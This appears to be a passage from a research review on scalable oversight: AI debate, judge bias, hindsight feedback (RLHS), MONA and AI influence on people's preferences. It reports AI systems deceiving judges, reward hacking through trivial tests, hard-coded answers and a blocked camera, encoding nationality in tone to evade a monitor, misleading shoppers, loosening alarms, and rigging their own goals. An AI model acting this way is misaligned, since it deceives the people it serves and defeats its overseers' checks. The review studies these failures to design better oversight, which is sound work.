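Judges nearly always started close to 50%, so accuracy in human debates rose from about chance to 84% in fewer than three rounds on average. The information gain looks much smaller. Gaining one bit doubles the probability assigned to the correct answer, so 0.09 bits a round over 2.7 rounds is equivalent to moving from 50% to only about 59%. Confident mistakes account for much of the gap, because a judge who goes from 50% to 99% on the right answer gains about one bit, while one who goes to 99% on the wrong answer loses more than five and a half.

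By this score, only the human debates were worth holding, because judges in the other three settings would have done better on average to say 50% and stop immediately. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. In human consultancy, that penalty averaged at most 0.2, and a judge who was right 74% of the time and always said 74% would score −0.83 before it was applied. The remaining loss came from misplaced confidence.

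In one debate, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the judge had to decide why a Russian spy in a story had sold weapons to some Cubans. The judge's probability on the correct answer was 50% at the start, 30% after the first round, 60% after the second and 99% after the third. Locking the judgment after the first round would have produced a wrong verdict and a score of about −1.7 or worse. The judge continued and scored better than −0.2.

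Judges who reached wrong verdicts had often stopped too soon. In 25% of wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. But these percentages cover only about eight debates, and the case for the rule also depends on how often judges who stopped after one round were right.

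The GPT-4 results are out of date in one important respect, the model's skill at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 consultants defended the wrong answer and only 74% when they defended the right one, because the model lied badly and often gave itself away. Human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of the cases where they argued for the wrong answer. Current models are probably closer to those human consultants at deceiving judges, if not better.

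### How many rounds are enough

Later work narrowed the conditions under which debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues, who used weaker AI models as judges, found small or no gains when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding relevant passages rather than from judges evaluating arguments better.

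In their own experiment, published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles and argue for each solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the judges of the science fiction stories, this judge could see the whole problem. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

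Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points, though one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. A single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit. On the programming problems where the researchers tested it, adding a second consultant to argue for its own solution did not close the gap with debate.

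The critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairings where the critique didn't help. One of those judges worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With one, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge started to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it.

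These results are compatible with the human debates, in which stopping after one round seemed to cause errors. Judges who cannot see the story need further rounds to bring out more of it, but a judge who has the whole patch can test a critic's objection directly and may gain nothing from another exchange. For software review, it seems reasonable to get one independent critique, check it against the code and then lock the judgment. However, nobody has yet shown that human judges would do equally well without rebuttals, and the experiment did not test whether rebuttals are useful for training.

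The timing of the lock also affects what the debaters write. Michael and colleagues note that one- and two-turn debates in earlier experiments had not helped judges, and suggest that debaters argue more honestly when another round might always follow. A debater who knows which round is last can make a false claim in it that nobody has a chance to refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias in favour of the second debater when debaters speak in turn. If both sides submit their final statements at the same time, neither gets the last word before the lock.

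### When a judge investigates an answer they have already seen

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a severe test for reviewers, who more often face a model that is usually right. Deferring to such a model is sensible but also risky. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in two experiments, telling participants that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

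In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability, talked to the model for as long as they liked, then gave another. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by always copying the model's answer. On average, they moved towards that answer even when it was wrong. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

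Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This group moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant. The group's Brier scores were about 14% worse, probably because the model was right three times in four, so being confident in its answer usually improved the score. The chance to earn a £6 bonus for good questioning had no detectable effect.

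In 72 conversations, the participant ended up with the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions or combined the model's answers to different questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would be less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

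Study 2 gave people a much better chance to check. The 106 participants were UK-based freelancers who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read the model's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. One group also received a list from the same model of things to look up.

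Participants were more confident in the model's answers after the research than before it, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true in the second wave of participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer. Final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, so the list did not help. Ten people who did the research without AI also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

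Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. An ideal judge who understood how reliable the sources were would, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer after more research, so growing confidence is a sign of error. But bias may not explain all of the increase, because the questions that mislead a model may be ones where the available information also misleads people. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some participants research the same questions before they see the model's answer.

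The experiments used old models, both from 2023. Participants in Study 1 talked to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, although the paper also attributes the 75% accuracy to gpt-4-0613, the model used in Study 2. Newer models are right more often, so deferring to them works more often, but they are probably also more convincing when wrong, so each failure is harder to catch. We can't tell from these experiments which change matters more.

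They do show that online research is no longer an independent check once the researcher knows which answer to look for. Hiding the AI's answer may not always be enough, because a judge can often guess it. For example, a reviewer who records a judgment before reading the AI's explanation of a patch still knows that the AI submitted it as a working patch, and that claim can still influence the judgment.

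### What an early lock would save and what it would give up

An early lock stops judges from abandoning right answers, but also from correcting wrong ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) contains data for comparing these two effects. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, in 448 sessions of each kind. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The shares below are calculated from the reported accuracies and the share of answers that changed.

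| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 8.6% | 15.5% | +6.9 points |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 10.6% | 17.6% | +7.0 points |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 22.9% | 15.5% | −7.4 points |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 14.9% | 19.9% | +5.0 points |

Mainstream judges corrected the same share of answers under both methods. Consultancy did worse because it led them to abandon far more right answers. Locking their judgments before the consultancy would have helped them, while locking before the debate would have lost about seven points of accuracy. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

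A newer experiment with a stronger model supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it appears to. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. But the debate group began below chance, so random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

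Study 1 of Recchia and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how a single adviser that is usually right affects people's accuracy. Participants correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions it got right. If their unaided accuracy was 55% on both kinds of question, the conversation raised their accuracy by 27 points when the model was right and lowered it by 17 when it was wrong.

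If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, locking early is better only when the model is right less than about 39% of the time. The threshold rises to about 65% if accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad, and to about 93% if it is twenty times as bad. For a model that is right 75% of the time, locking early makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer is nearly five times as bad. These thresholds assume that people would defer to the model equally whatever its accuracy, which is unlikely, so they show the direction of the trade-off better than its exact size.

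This calculation applies only to the judgment that decides the action. An early judgment kept on file can still serve as an independent vote, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. Suppose a reviewer who researches alone is right 73% of the time, like the unaided group in Study 2, and the model is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right on 89% of the questions where they agree, though shared errors would lower that figure. If the reviewer has read the model's answer first, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

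## Judging before or after the consequences are known

An AI's explanation can change what a reviewer expects a patch to do, but not what the patch does once it is running. This is a reason to judge the patch after its consequences are known, and developers can often wait that long when they collect judgments only for training. But in 2025, two groups of researchers proposed opposite training methods. In one, judges rate an AI's work after seeing what it led to, while in the other they rate it beforehand and the outcome doesn't affect the rating.

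### Rating an answer after its consequences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, so they have to guess its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards an AI for creating false hopes. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters see simulated consequences before they rate the answer.

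They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation with an AI. Let s be the true state of the world, z the person's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) the utility the person can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. In simplified notation,

foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · EU(s, z)

Here b is what the person believes after the conversation, and P comes from a world model, a simulator that has not seen the conversation. What the AI said affects both values, because it influences what the person does next. But only the foresight value also rises when the AI makes the person too optimistic.

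Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in the shop has it. Buying an unsuitable television is worth −1, buying the cheapest suitable one +1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot falsely says that one of the three has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure this is true, buying that television has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 but a hindsight value of −1. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0, so training on immediate ratings favours the false answer.

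The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly gave the television a 20% chance of having 8K, the lie would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still worse than honesty. The chatbot cannot raise that score by being more persuasive. The lie would outscore honesty only if the simulator put the chance above 50%.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing courses. For each comparison, the procedure was:

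1. A simulated customer talks to chatbots from two shops and decides what to buy.
2. The simulator reveals the outcome. In the main version, called partial hindsight, a buyer learns only whether the chosen product meets the requirement.
3. The simulated customer says which shop gave better service.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these preferences, as in ordinary training from feedback.

The open language model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the judge and the simulator. The table shows results for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, in the shopping task. Ratings and utility are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

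| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The researchers then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people, 100 per version. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the service once before buyers learned whether the product was suitable and once after. Buyers could then return it.

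| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. But the purchases were imaginary, and the task took about five minutes. The experimenters also chose each requirement, so participants had no wishes of their own for the chatbot to change.

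The feedback used in training came from a model, so the results also depend on whether people would have given similar feedback. In a separate check, the majority of 30 people agreed with the model's preference in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would happen about one time in ten even if the majority agreed with the model in only 80% of such scenarios.

Partial hindsight also left the chatbot a way to mislead customers. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have learned that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper model had them too. Showing the judge what would have happened under the other choices would expose the omission, which is easier to do in a simulator than in real life.

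Someone must also decide how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps is at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of possible rewards per step and γ is the discount applied to each further step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the total possible reward is 10, and the error is at most about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. This guarantee is reassuring only if late consequences matter less, but a patch that corrupts a company's backups may do no visible harm for a year and then ruin the company.

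### Rating each step before its consequences

Outcomes can mislead a judge too, especially when an AI can influence how people measure them. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the system's designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, at least two of which are needed together. An early step may look harmless by itself, and developers who do not recognise the hack cannot change the reward to discourage it.

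Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes how much credit each step receives in training:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** credit for step i = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- **MONA:** credit for step i = rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here r is the reward at each step, and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. In ordinary training, a step that sets up a trick earns credit when the trick works, whereas with MONA it earns credit only if the overseer considered it a good idea.

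Overseers can take their time over a judgment that is fixed before the outcome, as long as the actual outcome doesn't influence it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could involve a whole research project.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, using the same step-by-step feedback for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code, judged by thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.

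In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten version. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could have without that information.

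The third environment is a grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original researchers' data that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. An agent trained with MONA cheated 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

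These environments show that the method can work, but the researchers designed them to make cheating attractive. In the programming task, they told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

MONA's main drawback is that the AI won't learn a good strategy if the overseer cannot see why it is good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating it beforehand would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can still outperform an expert. If the approval equals the value an expert could obtain from the resulting position, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. The proof assumes perfect estimates and training.

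MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. A model can still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers, or flatter the overseer when seeking approval. Smaller steps can help an overseer notice such tricks, but the overseer then has more steps to judge.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still catch most reward hacking. The problem has since become more pressing. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents often hard-code answers to tests, exploit the tests themselves and reason explicitly about fooling the grader.

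Some developers still rely on detection. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models, describes a grader that gives a reward of zero to any attempt it confirms as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. That figure excludes hacks the grader did not detect, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

In the grid experiment, MONA's overseer knew the ideal strategy, unlike real overseers. Heath replaced this overseer with two simple classifiers that learned from examples to predict intended and hacking behaviour. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The experiment is therefore weak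 evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

### Why the two methods disagree

RLHS is useful when people are bad at predicting outcomes but good at recognising them, while MONA is useful when an outcome can look good for reasons the judge does not understand. Both problems can occur in the same example.

Suppose an AI has to stop a company's payment service from failing. It can first change the service's alarms and then apply a fix. The company wants a month without faults, but it learns about faults only through the alarms.

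| Plan | Reviewer's forecast of a clean month | Clean months on record | Clean months in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarms alone and repair the cause | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Leave the alarms alone and apply an impressive but flawed fix | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Loosen the alarms and apply a crude fix | 50% | 98% | 30% |

If the AI considers only the repair and the impressive fix, the company should train on the record, because the forecasts rate the impressive fix higher. If it considers only the repair and the loosened alarms, the company should train on the forecasts, because loosening the alarms leads to a better record. With MONA, the reviewer would mark down the change to the alarms when the AI proposed it, and the clean record afterwards would not raise the reward for that step. But if all three plans are available, neither signal works, because the impressive fix has the best forecasts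 and the loosened alarms have the best record.

A simulator could identify the best plan if it tracked actual faults, but it would repeat the company's mistake if it tracked only alarms. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when they let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten application. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the copy responded to that signal.

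They cite this result as a warning against the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend. The warning is fair when outcomes are scored by the wrong standard, as in the loan task, which rewarded using nationality. In the television shop, the outcome score measured exactly what the customer wanted, so the loan result doesn't show that hindsight feedback would fail there.

The company could also combine the two judgments. In the example, it could reject any plan with a forecast below 60% and then reward the remaining plans according to the record, which would select the repair. But once the record influences the reward, the AI would gain by making the looser alarms look sensible enough to pass. Neither paper tests such a combination. A safer version might leave the outcome out of the AI's reward and show it only to the reviewer, who could learn that impressive fixes often fail.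 Even then, the reviewer would gradually learn from false records to approve of loosened alarms, so someone would have to check the records independently.

If the only problem is that a good judgment arrives late, developers can begin training before they have it. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) stores unfinished evaluations and, when each result arrives, adds a correction to a later training update. Under certain assumptions, the total correction is unbiased if every delayed result eventually enters training, and the bias grows in proportion to the share that never does. So far the evidence comes from a small, simplified decision problem. The method also doesn't establish whether the late judgment is more trustworthy than the early one.

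### How knowing the outcome changes human judgment

The judge in the RLHS training was a model. If people were the judges, two biases could affect their ratings. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse depending on how it turned out.

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Those he told that the British had won gave it 57%, even though he had asked them to judge from the description alone. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but knowing it still biased their answers.

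Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. In one of their cases, a doctor recommends a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Participants who were asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected theirs. Aiyer and colleagues published a replication with 692 people in 2023, in which ratings for good and bad outcomes differed by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

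Outcome bias does less harm in training than one might expect. Suppose that patches of a certain kind run cleanly 90% of the time, and that a clean run is worth +1 and a fault −3. Shipping one is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. If raters score each outcome this way, they will unfairly penalize many reasonable decisions, but the luck averages out, and the AI correctly learns that such patches are worth shipping.

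The problem arises when raters overreact to bad outcomes. If a fault upsets them enough that they give it −10, the average reward becomes 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the AI learns not to ship these patches. Averaging also does little to protect a human reviewer whose manager judges them on three or four memorable cases.

Keeping a written forecast solves part of the problem, because a company then does not have to rely on people's memories of what they predicted. In another study from 1975, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

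It is less clear that the forecast would make a later evaluation fairer, since a correct starting score did not prevent bias in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment. Recording reasons may help more than recording a number. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues reduced hindsight bias among neuropsychologists by asking them for a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct.

A company can judge whether a decision was reasonable without outcome bias by asking someone who does not know how it turned out. That evaluator would still have to predict the consequences, and the AI's explanation could mislead them as it misled the original reviewer. The company should therefore also record the outcome separately, to learn which kinds of patch its evaluators consistently misjudge.

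### When the AI can change what people want

Waiting for consequences also assumes that the person judging them still wants the same things. In the television example, a chatbot could sell a customer an unsuitable television and then persuade them that 8K resolution never mattered. The customer would rate the purchase highly even though it failed their original requirement.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its goal while already acting on it. Their example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine, asks one parent for advice and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so a child who adopts it as a goal earns 10, while one who adopts medicine earns 1. What the parents would say makes all the difference:

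- **Uninfluenceable:** the parents agree, but the child does not yet know on what. Asking either one just reveals a fact.
- **Riggable:** the child knows that the mother would say banking and the father medicine. By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the goal.
- **Unriggable but influenceable:** each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other. The choice of parent does not change the odds, but if the parents disagree, it still determines the goal.

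An agent that can rig the process may do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 5 and asking the father doesn't change it. The child still asks the mother, because banking then gives 10 − 5 = 5, which is more than the 1 from medicine. But if banking is the right goal, the child gets 5 instead of 10, and if medicine is the right goal, it gets −4 instead of 1.

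In the same way, an AI that could choose its reviewer would pick the most lenient one, even if that delayed the patch. The company can prevent this by assigning the reviewer itself.

Unriggability is harder to rely on because it constrains only an average. The agent's expected goal is a martingale, like an ideal judge's probability, so the agent cannot shift it on average, but it may still be able to manipulate individual cases. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss. Its goal is to win, but before the toss it can swap this goal so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. It makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The chance that its goal is a white victory is 50% with or without the swap, so an auditor who checked only the average would find nothing wrong.

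The paper also offers a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, in which the agent pursues the goal it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default behaviour. A sealed judgment is a simple approximation of this. If the customer writes down "8K resolution" before talking to the chatbot, the chatbot cannot earn a reward by talking them out of it.

Sealing a preference is riskier than sealing a forecast, however, because people can have good reasons to want something new. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have given in to a craving or reconsidered how she wants to live.

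Carroll and colleagues compare two obvious policies using the example of an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially dislikes them and values the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100.

An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will show him the material despite the initial loss. Over three steps it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, which is more than it would get by leaving him alone. An AI that always uses Bob's initial preferences will never show him the material in this case. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it will show him the material forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their related example is a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences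 while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns.

Optimising only one step at a time, as MONA does, would protect the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories, because the first exposure is worth −100, but not the Bob who already likes them. Carroll and colleagues similarly conclude that a shorter planning horizon can reduce some incentives to influence people while creating others.

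The paper also compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. All eight have flaws. Some encourage influence that people would not want, and others are so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations. We also can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate. The numbers could be exactly the same if the AI were introducing Bob to something worthwhile that he disliked at first, and many people would approve of that.

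The difference lies in how the change came about, which a single rating made before or after it does not record. Alice could set a rule in advance for changing her mind, such as repeating the request a week later, after talking to her doctor or a friend. The assistant would then have less to gain from persuading her on a bad day, and she would not be held to a preference she no longer had.
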